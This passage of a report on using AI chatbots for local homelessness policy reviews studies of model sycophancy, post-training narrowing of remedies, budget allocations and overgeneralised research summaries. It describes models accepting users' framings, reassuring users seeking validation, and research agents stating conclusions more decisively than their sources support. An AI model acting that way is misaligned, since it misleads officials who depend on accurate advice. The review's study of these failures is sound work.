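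The evidence supports this explanation for some kinds of sycophancy, but hardly at all for framing acceptance. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice in three datasets of the kind that developers use for preference training. Preferred replies were more indirect and reassured the user more often (38 per cent against 33 per cent). But 18 per cent of preferred replies and 19 per cent of rejected ones accepted the user's framing, and the difference was not statistically significant. In 10,000 pairs from a fourth dataset, 55 per cent of both preferred and rejected replies accepted the framing.

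Yang and colleagues tested models at each stage of training. They used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which are among the few models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The base models already scored high on the ELEPHANT measure of framing acceptance, and for most models the rate stayed fairly stable through later training. Reassurance and indirectness, by contrast, jumped when developers trained the models on examples of instructions and good responses, which happens before preference training. Across three tests of sycophancy and three models, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

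Text prediction alone may be enough to make a model accept a question's framing. A base model learns to continue documents, and a document that opens with a question about treating addiction usually goes on to discuss treating addiction. This conjecture fits the results, but Yang and colleagues did not test it directly.

Approval could still have influenced the three small models in their study. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the text in the instruction examples, so the small models could have picked up the effects of that training indirectly. It is reasonably well supported that people reward reassuring replies, and that the three small models accepted framings before anyone trained them on preferences. Whether approval makes the large commercial chatbots accept framings more readily is still conjecture, because outsiders cannot test those systems after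 each stage of training.

Another possible cause is that models misjudge what users want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their assumptions about the user. In one version, the model listed its three most likely descriptions of the user, with a probability for each. In another, it scored nine possible assumptions from 0 to 1, including that the user wanted emotional support, wanted information or was right. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several from the Llama and Qwen families, though the smallest could not produce the required format.

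"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' stated assumptions about requests for personal advice and accounts of personal conflicts. It appeared in more than a quarter of GPT-4o and Gemini outputs on posts whose writers were in the wrong. In a sample of ordinary chatbot use, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing. The researchers then found patterns in the models' internal activity that matched the assumptions. Strengthening or weakening those patterns changed how sycophantic the replies were. The assumption that a user wants objectivity increased sycophancy, although the researchers had expected it to have the opposite effect.

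Cheng, Sieh and colleagues found that people expect objective information more often when they ask an AI system a question than when they ask another person the same question. A model that has learned from conversations between people may therefore offer comfort to someone who wanted an assessment. In policy work, a model might similarly assume that an official wants help carrying out a decision when she is still making it. Before it answers, she could ask the model what it assumes about her purpose and the problem. However, the study examined assumptions about users, so it doesn't show whether models can reliably list the assumptions in a policy question.

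### Telling a model to challenge the question

Instructing models to challenge doubtful premises works poorly. In the *ELEPHANT* tests, models told simply to be less accepting stopped accepting the user's framing even where they should have, so Cheng and colleagues added the words "when it is appropriate to do so". The models still misjudged when to challenge. With the revised instruction, GPT-4o accepted the framing in about 2 per cent of its replies to requests for advice, compared with 60 per cent for humans. But on statements with doubtful assumptions, where a challenge was most useful, its acceptance rate rose from 84 to 98 per cent. One of the Llama models challenged nearly everything in both sets.

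Challenging the user more often did not improve the advice either. Cheng, Yu and colleagues reported in *Social Sycophancy* (2025), an earlier version of the study, that GPT-4o, when instructed to challenge the user's framing, did so in "surface-level ways", while human advisers did so helpfully. They concluded that prompting could not easily reduce framing acceptance without making the reply worse. This conclusion rests on their reading of one model's replies, so it shows that the instruction can make advice worse but not how often it does.

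A chatbot told to question the premise about addiction might do so only superficially, opening with a sentence on the complexity of homelessness and then giving the same treatment plan as before. A useful challenge would point to something the official can check, such as how many people entering the city's shelters came straight from an eviction.

Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives worked better on some prompts. Its acceptance rate fell to about 21 per cent on the statements with doubtful assumptions and to about half on requests for advice. Cheng and colleagues warn that people may not want two opposing views on a sensitive personal matter, though an official preparing a decision would probably mind less. But two opposite views can omit the same remedy, as in the Gulf War debate described earlier. An answer that argues for and against more treatment places might still leave out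 evictions.

The researchers also tried further training on a small Llama model. Training against framing acceptance alone was largely ineffective. Training against reassurance and indirectness as well cut the model's acceptance of doubtful statements from about 82 to 35 per cent, but made less difference on requests for advice. Councils can make little use of this result because they usually have no control over how developers train chatbots.

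### Answering while naming the assumption

There are often good reasons to accept a user's frame. Suppose the councillors have spent two meetings on evidence about addiction, evictions and rents, and have voted to expand treatment. An official then asks a chatbot how to organise the new treatment places. Reopening the councillors' decision would waste her time, and a model has no mandate to overrule elected representatives on what the city should do first. The official may also know local facts that she didn't put in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues accept that challenging a framing can be inappropriate, and that models would be tiresome to use if they asked for clarification or evidence every time.

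The wording of a question rarely shows whether anyone has settled the frame. The same sentence could come from an official carrying out a vote or from a new recruit who had just read a newspaper column about drugs. Even a vote can settle only part of a frame. Councillors can legitimately vote to put treatment first, but their vote doesn't establish that addiction caused the rise in homelessness. If that claim is wrong, the official needs to know, even if she carries out the decision anyway.

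A model can serve both users by answering the question and naming the assumption it relies on. The treatment plan could begin, "This plan assumes that addiction is the main reason more people in the city are losing their homes. If your shelter records show that most arrivals followed an eviction, preventing evictions may do more." An official whose council has settled the matter can easily skip these two sentences. The new recruit learns of a cause she had not considered and where to look for evidence about it. The second test in the previous section requires this kind of declaration.

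Some users might take even this as a rebuke, and developers might fear that softening it would turn disagreement into flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the manner of a reply is separate from its judgement, so someone can be receptive and still disagree. Receptiveness means using language that shows willingness to engage with another person's view, for example by acknowledging it or pointing to common ground, while deference means changing one's own judgement to suit the other person.

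The researchers found that common measures of sycophancy confuse it with receptiveness. The score they examined combines reassurance, indirectness, positivity and framing acceptance. Among replies telling Reddit users that they were in the wrong, this score had a correlation of 0.64 with receptiveness. The sample included replies from people and from four models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers then had a model rewrite the human comments in more receptive language without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. A high total score is therefore poor evidence that a model has given up its own judgement. Because the total mixes framing acceptance with three other behaviours, a rise in it also does not show that acceptance of the user's premise has increased.

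In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions that reached the same verdict. The receptive versions of human comments scored 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point quality scale, but the gain for model replies was only 0.13 points. Participants also expected the asker to be more likely to listen to the receptive version. The general pattern held even among participants who thought the asker was in the wrong.

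Isley and colleagues call the combination of open engagement and unchanged judgement "receptive independence". Simply telling models to be more receptive could also make them more deferential. Anchoring a model first to its own independent judgement avoided this and still made its replies much more receptive.

An official could adapt the idea by first asking why homelessness is rising in the city, attaching the relevant records and suggesting no cause, and only then asking for the treatment plan. If the first answer stresses evictions and the second never mentions them, the difference probably comes from her wording. Chance variation between replies can look similar, and a later section explains how to measure such shifts. No one has shown that this order of questions improves policy advice, but it gives her a diagnosis that she did not supply herself.

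If a model opened every answer with a list of its assumptions, officials would probably stop reading them. It should name an assumption only when a different one would change the advice.

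## Which causes and remedies models mention and which they leave out

Even when a question suggests no cause, a model's answer will include some remedies and leave out others. Suppose an official asks what would reduce homelessness, and the answer covers house building, support workers and job training but not tenancy law. Tenancy law may be missing by chance, or it may be missing from nearly every answer the model gives. She can find out only by asking the same question many times and counting how often each remedy appears. This frequency is called the remedy's topic salience.

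### Counting remedies in repeated answers

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, studied which ideas become more or less common during post-training. They counted the remedies that 29 models proposed for climate change, then repeated part of the work for poverty and homelessness. They tested three models from each of eight open model families: a base model with around 8 billion parameters, a post-trained model of similar size, and a larger post-trained one. They also tested ClimateGPT, which was trained for climate questions, and four models from major developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

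The 64 prompts had similar meanings. Each combined one of four adjectives ("best", "most efficient", "most promising", "recommended"), one of four nouns ("approach", "action", "pathway", "solution") and one of four goals, such as resolving the climate crisis. Each asked for a one-sentence description of, for example, the most promising concrete pathway to the goal. The researchers ran every prompt 50 times on each of the 29 models, which produced 92,800 answers.

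GPT-5 mini then extracted key terms from the answers, such as "carbon tax" or "solar power". The researchers sorted 12,000 of these terms into topics, partly with software and partly by hand. The software then assigned each remaining term to the topic with the most similar terms. They ended up with 48 climate topics. In a sample they checked by hand, the software had chosen the right topic almost nine times in ten.

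Their first measure shows how varied a model's ideas are:

semantic spread = average distance between all pairs of key terms in the 50 answers to a prompt

Software represents each term as a list of numbers, and terms with similar meanings get similar lists. The spread is the average distance between pairs of lists. Suppose the terms are "wind power", "wind power" and "carbon tax", and the distance between the two different terms is 0.6. The three pairs have distances of 0, 0.6 and 0.6, so the spread is 0.4. A model that repeats itself has a low spread. Base models had the widest spread, followed by small post-trained models and then large post-trained models.

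Because the spread does not identify the ideas that disappeared, the researchers also estimated how post-training changed each topic. They used a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that separates the effect of interest from variation between groups. If y is the number of the 50 answers that mention a topic, and p is the probability that any one answer mentions it, then:

y ~ Binomial(50, p)

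ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁ × (small post-trained) + β₂ × (large post-trained) + family effect + prompt effect

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a mention, and its logarithm is the log-odds. The terms in brackets equal 1 for a model of that kind and 0 for any other, so α describes the base models, and β₁ and β₂ are the changes from that baseline. The family effect accounts for tendencies that models in a family share, for example if all Llama models mention nuclear power often. The prompt effect accounts for wordings that tend to bring up a particular topic.

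### Which remedies gained and which lost

On climate change, post-training made models mention renewable energy much more often, with a log-odds change of 3.8 in the large models. They mentioned socio-political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy less often. For example, the base version of Google's Gemma 2 called for a transformation of society that would start by recognising climate change as a problem of social and economic justice. The post-trained version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

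The four models from major developers mostly followed the same pattern, often more strongly. However, they mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open post-trained models did, and they favoured carbon pricing more. Some AI models therefore avoid nuclear power, but not all do.

The figure of 3.8 means that the odds of renewable energy appearing are about 45 times higher, since e^3.8 is about 45. Peter and colleagues describe the topic as about 45 times more likely to appear, but the effect on its probability depends on how common it was to begin with.

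| Share of answers that mention the topic at first | Share after the odds rise 45-fold | How many times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 43 |
| 1% | 31% | 31 |
| 5% | 70% | 14 |
| 50% | 98% | 2 |

A topic that starts at 5 per cent has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives 2.37, which corresponds to a probability of 2.37 / 3.37, or 70 per cent. That is still a very large increase, but it is 14-fold rather than 45-fold. A topic that half the answers already mentioned could at most become twice as common.

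For poverty and homelessness, the researchers compared the eight base models with the eight large post-trained ones, using 64 new prompts and 51,200 answers. The semantic spread fell from 0.71 in the base models to 0.59 in the post-trained ones. The next table shows four of the 64 topics. For illustration, its last column is calculated as if 5 per cent of base-model answers mentioned each topic.

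| Remedy | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds | Share of answers, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | +3.3 | × 27 | 59% |
| Reskilling | +2.4 | × 11 | 37% |
| Landlordship reform | −3.1 | ÷ 22 | 0.2% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | ÷ 27 | 0.2% |

On that assumption, an official who collected 1,000 answers from the base models would see landlordship reform about 50 times, compared with about twice in 1,000 answers from the large post-trained models. Peter and colleagues argue that this matters because a basic income helps people pay for housing but does nothing about evictions or landlords who raise rents to maximise profit.

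The topic names can lead readers to conclude more than the counts support. Frequent terms under "landlordship reform" include both amending landlord laws and abolishing landlords. Eviction prevention and tenant protection form a separate topic, so the fall in mentions of landlordship reform does not show that models leave out legal help for tenants. The climate topic "alternative economic systems" includes green finance, which many banks already offer, and "socio-political approaches" includes phrases such as "political will" that don't describe a particular remedy.

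Post-training made universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, more common in answers about poverty, while changes to landlord law became rarer. A universal basic income would be among the largest changes any welfare state has made, so this result also complicates the common view, which the Institute for Government shared, that models seldom propose anything radical. Part of the reason may be that people have written a great deal about basic income, though the study did not test this.

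Less evidence exists on the causes that models name. Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business, describes one study in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* He and his students asked four chatbots, all now several generations old, about the causes and consequences of nine environmental problems and the solutions to them. The chatbots attributed the problems to governments far more often than to businesses or financial organisations. They also favoured technology, education and public awareness over more radical remedies, and almost never used the term "environmental justice".

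An answer can leave out an important cause or remedy without contradicting any scientific finding. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that models' attitudes to sustainability largely matched the scientific consensus, but it also cites evidence that models rarely hold investors accountable for environmental damage. An official who checked an answer with this omission against the science would find little to correct and might never consider regulating investors.

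### What else could explain the narrowing

The prompts in the topic salience study encourage narrow answers. An assistant asked for the best solution in one sentence should pick one or two ideas, and the researchers also cut every answer off at 100 tokens. The word "concrete" in the prompts probably had an effect too, since it gives a model that follows instructions a reason to leave out "systemic change". Some models took the word to mean the building material. OLMo 3, for example, recommended a reinforced concrete structure as the way to survive climate change.

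Some of the homelessness prompts nearly described a basic income, such as one that asked how to "guarantee sufficient income and reliable shelter for all". The base models received the same goals, so the wording alone cannot explain the difference between the two groups. But post-trained models may follow the wording of a request more closely, and if so, part of the rise in mentions of basic income would be framing acceptance.

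The two groups also received different prompts. The base models were given the start of a sentence to continue ("If I had to describe the best concrete solution..."), while the post-trained models were given an instruction. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared base and post-trained models on story writing, using both a text to complete and a chat format. Post-training reduced diversity in every model, and the chat format usually reduced it further. The format therefore probably explains some of the narrowing, but not all of it.

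The homelessness results also combine the effects of size and post-training, because the study had no large base models and compared small ones with large post-trained models. *BARE* (2025) compares two versions of Llama 3.1 that both have 70 billion parameters. When asked to write posts for online discussion groups, the base version covered 19 of 20 subjects in 500 attempts, and the post-trained version covered 14. Post-training can narrow the range of subjects even when size stays the same.

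The models from major developers that the study calls "leading" were fast, cheap versions, chosen because sampling the best models thousands of times would have cost too much. An official with a subscription to a stronger model might get a wider range of remedies, though some evidence suggests the improvement would be small. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested frontier models in two domains with many valid answers and found that the models often returned to a small set of standard answers.

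A base model also can't serve as a standard of truth, because it reflects what was common in the training text before post-training, and that text may itself overstate or neglect a remedy. Peter and colleagues chose it because it allows a controlled comparison, and they say it cannot show whether the topics are any good. A comparison with specialists would help judge that. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses decision scenarios about homelessness to compare models' policy choices with those of experts. Because the scenarios supply the choices, they aren't suited to finding remedies that a model never mentions.

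### Brainstorming and specialised models

Peter and colleagues tried to recover some of the missing topics by asking the four models from major developers to brainstorm first. The models listed 15 ideas, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then answered the original one-sentence question. The researchers scored only the final sentence. Renewable energy and energy efficiency, which had appeared in almost every answer, became less common, as did clean transport. Alternative economic systems appeared somewhat more often, though most answers still left them out.

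In one published example, the model's revised list included a ban on diesel fleets and payments to farmers who store carbon in their soil. When asked for a single best approach, the model left both of these less common ideas out of its final sentence and returned to electrification, low-carbon materials and cutting methane. An official who brainstorms with a chatbot should therefore keep the list and compare the options herself.

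ClimateGPT preserved more variety than the other post-trained models, and its topic frequencies were the closest to the base models', though it still promoted some topics and suppressed others. The researchers conclude that a range of specialised models would preserve more perspectives than a few general ones. One model on one subject is thin evidence for that conclusion, and they did not test a specialised model, or the brainstorming prompt, on homelessness.

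### How models divide a social budget

A model can mention any number of remedies, but dividing a fixed budget forces it to choose between them. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion) among 12 areas containing 72 budget lines. The prompt gave each country's total and described its main social problems. Each model produced six budgets per country, 48 in all.

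The researchers compared the results with approximate European spending shares, based on OECD and Eurostat figures. The last column below, added here for comparison, shows what each area would get if the money were divided equally among the 72 lines.

| Area | Approximate real share | Average of the four models | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15% | 7% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 15% |
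| Family | 8–10% | 6% | 8% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 10% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 9% | 10% |

The models gave pensions about a third of their real share and housing more than four times its real share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán had expected the models to give housing too little. They suggest that the models reflect public debate, where housing and youth unemployment are prominent, more than public accounts, where pensions dominate. For Spain, GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9 per cent, or about 31 billion dollars, when their real share would be around 166 billion. Claude gave them 25.6 per cent.

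Public debate is only one possible explanation. The prompts mentioned Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment and Germany's housing shortages, so the models may have followed the prompts' emphasis. But the prompts also mentioned ageing in both countries, and pensions still got far less than their real share. The list of budget lines may have mattered too. Housing had seven lines and pensions had five, and the average housing allocation is close to what an equal split across all lines would give. An official who gives a model a long list of headings may get a budget that partly reflects how she drew up the list.

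The comparison also exaggerates some of the gaps, because the real shares leave out education, justice and the environment, which the models had to fund from the same total. If we count only the five areas in the table, the models gave pensions about 26 per cent, compared with 49 per cent in reality, a shortfall of about half rather than two-thirds. The gap for health almost disappears, at 31 per cent against 32, and the excess for housing grows, at about 15 per cent against 2.

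The reported statistical tests are weaker evidence than they appear to be. One test compares two models by counting, over all pairs of runs, how often one model's figure is higher than the other's. Six runs per model give only 36 pairs, but the paper reports values of 555 and 628 for pensions. The researchers apparently pooled the separate budget lines, which are not independent. Some differences are still clear without a test. For example, Claude's six figures for Spanish pensions were all between about 24 and 26 per cent, far above GPT-4o's average.

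Whether a model's budget should match actual spending depends on the question. The state has already promised most pension money to its recipients, so a government drafting next year's budget could not adopt GPT-4o's proposal. But a government deciding how to spend additional money might reasonably put more of it into housing. A model can also allocate a lot of money to housing and still leave out changes to tenancy law, which cost the government little.

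GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced nearly the same budget for Spain as for Germany, although the prompts described different problems. Only Claude changed its priorities noticeably, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany. A model's advice may therefore not reflect the local situation that a council describes in its prompt. Asking a second model may not help much either, since the Spanish budgets from Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, had a correlation of 0.99.

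### How model answers compare with a web search

An official not using a chatbot would probably search the web, so search results are a more practical comparison than a base model or a national budget. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 models with Google on 155 topics. Thirty were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and the rest were historical events and public figures from 12 countries. The researchers asked the models about each topic in 200 ways, broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and grouped those that meant the same thing.

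They then used a measure that ecologists apply to species, the Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model mentions four remedies equally often, D is 4. If one remedy accounts for 85 per cent of the mentions and the other three for 5 per cent each, D is only 1.8. It takes a larger sample to cover a varied source than a repetitive one, so the researchers trimmed the models' samples to the same estimated completeness before comparing them.

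Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, which is evidence against the fear that models are steadily narrowing what people can learn. But every model scored lower for diversity than the top 40 search results. The search results scored 3,110, which is 18.7 per cent higher than the 2,621 scored by the best model, GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger because the sample of search results was less complete. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, as Peter and colleagues also found.

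Giving the models text from search results raised their average diversity by about 70 per cent, though the benefit depended on how varied the retrieved pages were. The researchers searched from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles about eight countries, in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims matched the English articles significantly better. An official who asks in English about another country's housing policy may therefore get English speakers' account of it.

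These figures measure the variety of claims, and a false or irrelevant claim adds as much variety as a useful one. Few officials would read all forty web pages, which take far longer to read than one answer. None of the topics involved a choice between policies, so a council cannot use the 18.7 per cent figure to estimate how many remedies it would miss. The results do support the modest habit of turning on web search or attaching varied documents, including some from tenants' groups and landlords, before asking a model for remedies.

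### When losing an idea is an improvement

Post-training is supposed to remove some ideas. Base models produce a lot of poor text, and a wide range of remedies doesn't help if many are useless. One base model in the climate study answered the question about surviving climate change with a wish for a beautiful world where everyone ate plants. Peter and colleagues filtered out irrelevant terms, but their method cannot separate good remedies from bad ones. They accept that maximising diversity could bring back harmful or toxic views, and that losing some ideas may be desirable.

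*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) gives the most direct evidence for this defence. The study put 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended ones to the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a small, old model. The chat version's answers were more alike than the base version's. But when a base answer to an open-ended question included something the chat answer left out, the base answer was usually unhelpful.

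The chat version's replies to the controversial questions were also about 11 times as long as the base model's. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version usually presented both sides. One answer from the chat version might therefore contain most of the different opinions an official might get by asking the base model five times. However, GPT-4 judged which answers were helpful, and as a post-trained model it may favour answers written in its own style.

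Other studies support part of this defence. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only valid outputs and found that post-trained models produced a wider range of meanings than base models. The post-trained models' valid outputs repeated one another more, but there were many more of them. The tasks were programming and creative writing, where people can agree on what counts as valid more easily than in housing policy. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that the chat format reduces diversity but helps models write better answers.

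For these reasons, the climate and homelessness results are a weaker guide to normal use. A model limited to one sentence has less room to list several remedies, so an official who asks for three pages would probably see more of them than the counts suggest. She might still see fewer than a search would offer, since the models in the web comparison also wrote long answers.

Post-training probably also makes some remedies rarer for reasons other than their quality. It made nuclear power rarer in the open models, yet the models from major developers mentioned it often. If post-training removed only weak ideas, we would expect it to have a similar effect on nuclear power in both groups. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders can't test the base versions of most of the major developers' models.

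Peter and colleagues don't say who should decide which ideas deserve to disappear. A council can narrow that question to the decision it faces. If it has no power over tenancy law, it loses little when a model leaves out the abolition of private landlords, but it loses a usable option when the model leaves out legal help for tenants. Officials can catch such gaps by listing the remedies within their power before they ask the model, which is the basis of the coverage check described in a later section.

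## What is lost when models summarise research for policy

Suppose an official trying to find out which remedies on her list work asks a model what research shows about free legal help for tenants facing eviction. The model finds a relevant trial and reports its result. The summary can mislead her even though the result is real, because a finding holds for certain people under certain conditions and its size is uncertain. A summary that leaves out these details can overgeneralise, which means stating a finding more broadly than the study supports.

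### One finding, shortened four times

Imagine a trial in two cities with 400 families who had children and had received an eviction notice. The researchers offered a free lawyer to half of the families, chosen at random. Within a year, 36 of those 200 families (18 per cent) had lost their home, compared with 54 of the other 200 (27 per cent). The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 1 to 17 points.

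| | Summary | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Among 400 families with children in two cities who had received an eviction notice, 18 per cent of those offered a free lawyer lost their home within a year, against 27 per cent of the others (difference 9 points, interval 1 to 17). | Very little |
| 2 | Among families with children in two cities who had received an eviction notice, those offered a free lawyer were less likely to lose their home within a year. | Size and uncertainty |
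| 3 | Families offered a free lawyer were less likely to lose their home. | The cities, the eviction notice and the time limit |
| 4 | Legal help prevents homelessness. | The families, the lawyer and the outcome that the researchers measured |
| 5 | Councils should fund legal help for tenants. | The finding itself |

Each version is slightly shorter than the one before, but each edit removes something the council needs. Suppose a lawyer costs £900 per family. Helping 100 families costs £90,000 and, at the measured effect, keeps nine of them in their homes, at £10,000 each. If the effect is at the bottom of the interval, the same £90,000 keeps only one family housed. If it is at the top, the money keeps 17 housed, at about £5,300 each. If another programme can keep a family housed for £20,000, legal help is better value only if its effect is larger than 4.5 percentage points. The trial suggests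 that it is but does not rule out a smaller effect, and the second version omits the information a reader would need to see this.

The third version could lead the council to offer lawyers to tenants who have not received a notice. If only 3 per cent of those tenants would lose their home within a year, the service could save at most three homes per 100 tenants, at £30,000 per home. Under the fourth version, a telephone advice line or a service for single adults would count as legal help, though the trial tested neither. The fourth version also replaces "losing a home" with "becoming homeless", although some evicted families move in with relatives and never appear in the narrower counts of homelessness.

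Some lost details matter less than others. If the courts in the two cities work much like the council's own, leaving out where the trial took place probably wouldn't change how the options rank.

### How often models broaden a finding

In the largest study of the problem, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Science* and *Nature*. The other 600 were summaries of full medical articles.

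The researchers classed a text's conclusions as generalised if they contained at least one of three features: a generic (a present-tense claim about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"), a result reported in the present tense, or a recommendation to act. They compared how many summaries and how many original papers had generalised conclusions, but did not judge whether the original papers' evidence supported their conclusions.

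| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had generalised conclusions. Only 20 of the abstracts had such conclusions, so the rates for Llama 3.3, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o were 26 to 73 percentage points higher than the originals, depending on the model and the request. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that Claude models kept to the scope of the originals, because the differences were not statistically significant. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had generalised conclusions twice as often as the abstracts, and the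 difference only narrowly missed significance, so the non-significant result is weak evidence that the model preserved their scope.

In one published example close to policy work, researchers wrote that their findings had implications for government communicators and invited a new look at how the design of information affects behaviour. Claude 2 turned this into a suggestion that government communicators should consider more formal designs.

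The extra generalisations come almost entirely from medicine, where authors usually report results in the past tense. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the total shows that 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts already had generalised conclusions, compared with 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. A model can do little to broaden a conclusion if a housing researcher has already written "legal help prevents homelessness" in her abstract.

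The coding also misses some of the losses in the invented example. The second and third versions would pass because they use the past tense and recommend nothing, although they drop the size of the effect and the conditions. The coding also flags changes that may be harmless. One original stated that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, which became "does not significantly increase" in the summary. The rates therefore measure a change in wording that often accompanies overgeneralisation, and some readers would call fewer of these summaries misleading.

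Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion to 1.9 times those with a simple request. The number of DeepSeek summaries with such conclusions rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether the instruction works like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Asking the model to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference.

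The researchers also compared the models' summaries with summaries of medical articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for other doctors. For 100 articles, the specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a model summary containing them were almost five times those for a specialist's summary. This comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but no Claude model. It also set a high standard for the human side, since press officers have more reason than specialists to exaggerate. According to *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies of news and other media suggest that human writers inflate around 30 per cent of scientific findings.

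### Evidence from newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models generally did worse than older ones, but the newest models they tested date from early 2025. Later tests still find the problem, but they use different measures, so it is unclear whether the rates in the table have since risen or fallen.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models preserve the certainty of scientific findings. They asked five models, most of them small, to paraphrase 397 sentences reporting findings, or to rewrite them as news. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Paraphrasing changed the certainty in 38 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and rewriting as news changed it in 44 to 75 per cent. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Two models tended to replace "we find" with the language of science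 journalism, writing that scientists "discovered" something. GPT-5.4 mini's judgements matched the average human judgement better than a typical annotator's did, but the annotators often disagreed with one another, so judgements about small shifts in certainty are partly subjective.

Repeated rewriting can add to the distortion. When a small Claude 4.5 model paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it raised their stated certainty in 20 per cent of cases after one paraphrase and in 40 per cent after five. In a council, a model might rewrite the same finding for a literature summary, then a briefing note, then a speech.

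An official is now more likely to ask for a whole report with citations than for a summary of one abstract. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write such reports. They use "smoothing" to mean stating a conclusion more decisively than the sources warrant. Their software extracts each report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents twice for each one, once for support and once for anything that limits or contradicts it. A model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and the researchers treat 3 or more as materially misleading.

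Across four sets of questions, 25 to 27 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions reached that level, compared with 45 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 5 were rare, so most of the faulty conclusions had some support but went too far. Two OpenAI models did best here, whereas Claude models did best in the tests by Peters and Chin-Yee. The tests measure different things, but the change in order is a reason not to choose a model for evidence summaries based on an old ranking.

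Singha Roy and colleagues think that systems smooth partly because they read too little of what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited. However, Luna also smoothed less than most of the others, so how much a system reads cannot explain the differences between systems. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of papers. Claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in discussion sections, except in the social sciences and humanities. A model that reads only abstracts might therefore overstate medical research on homeless people more than social science research on evictions.

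An older result about sentiment is less relevant here. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, University of California San Diego, 2025) found that 21.86 per cent of summaries of news interviews and product reviews changed the sentiment of the original, for example from neutral to negative. The figure is an average over GPT-3.5 and three small open models, one of which changed the sentiment of product reviews more than twice as often as the others. Sentiment is also a weak proxy for a problem frame, because a summary can drop eviction as a cause and stay neutral in tone, or make a gloomy report neutral while keeping every cause and remedy.

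### How readers take an unqualified claim

The generic claim "Legal help prevents homelessness" does not state how many tenants it applies to. A housing researcher may take it as shorthand for a result from a few trials, while a councillor may take it as a rule. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers differ in this way, using 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Participants read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, each written as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

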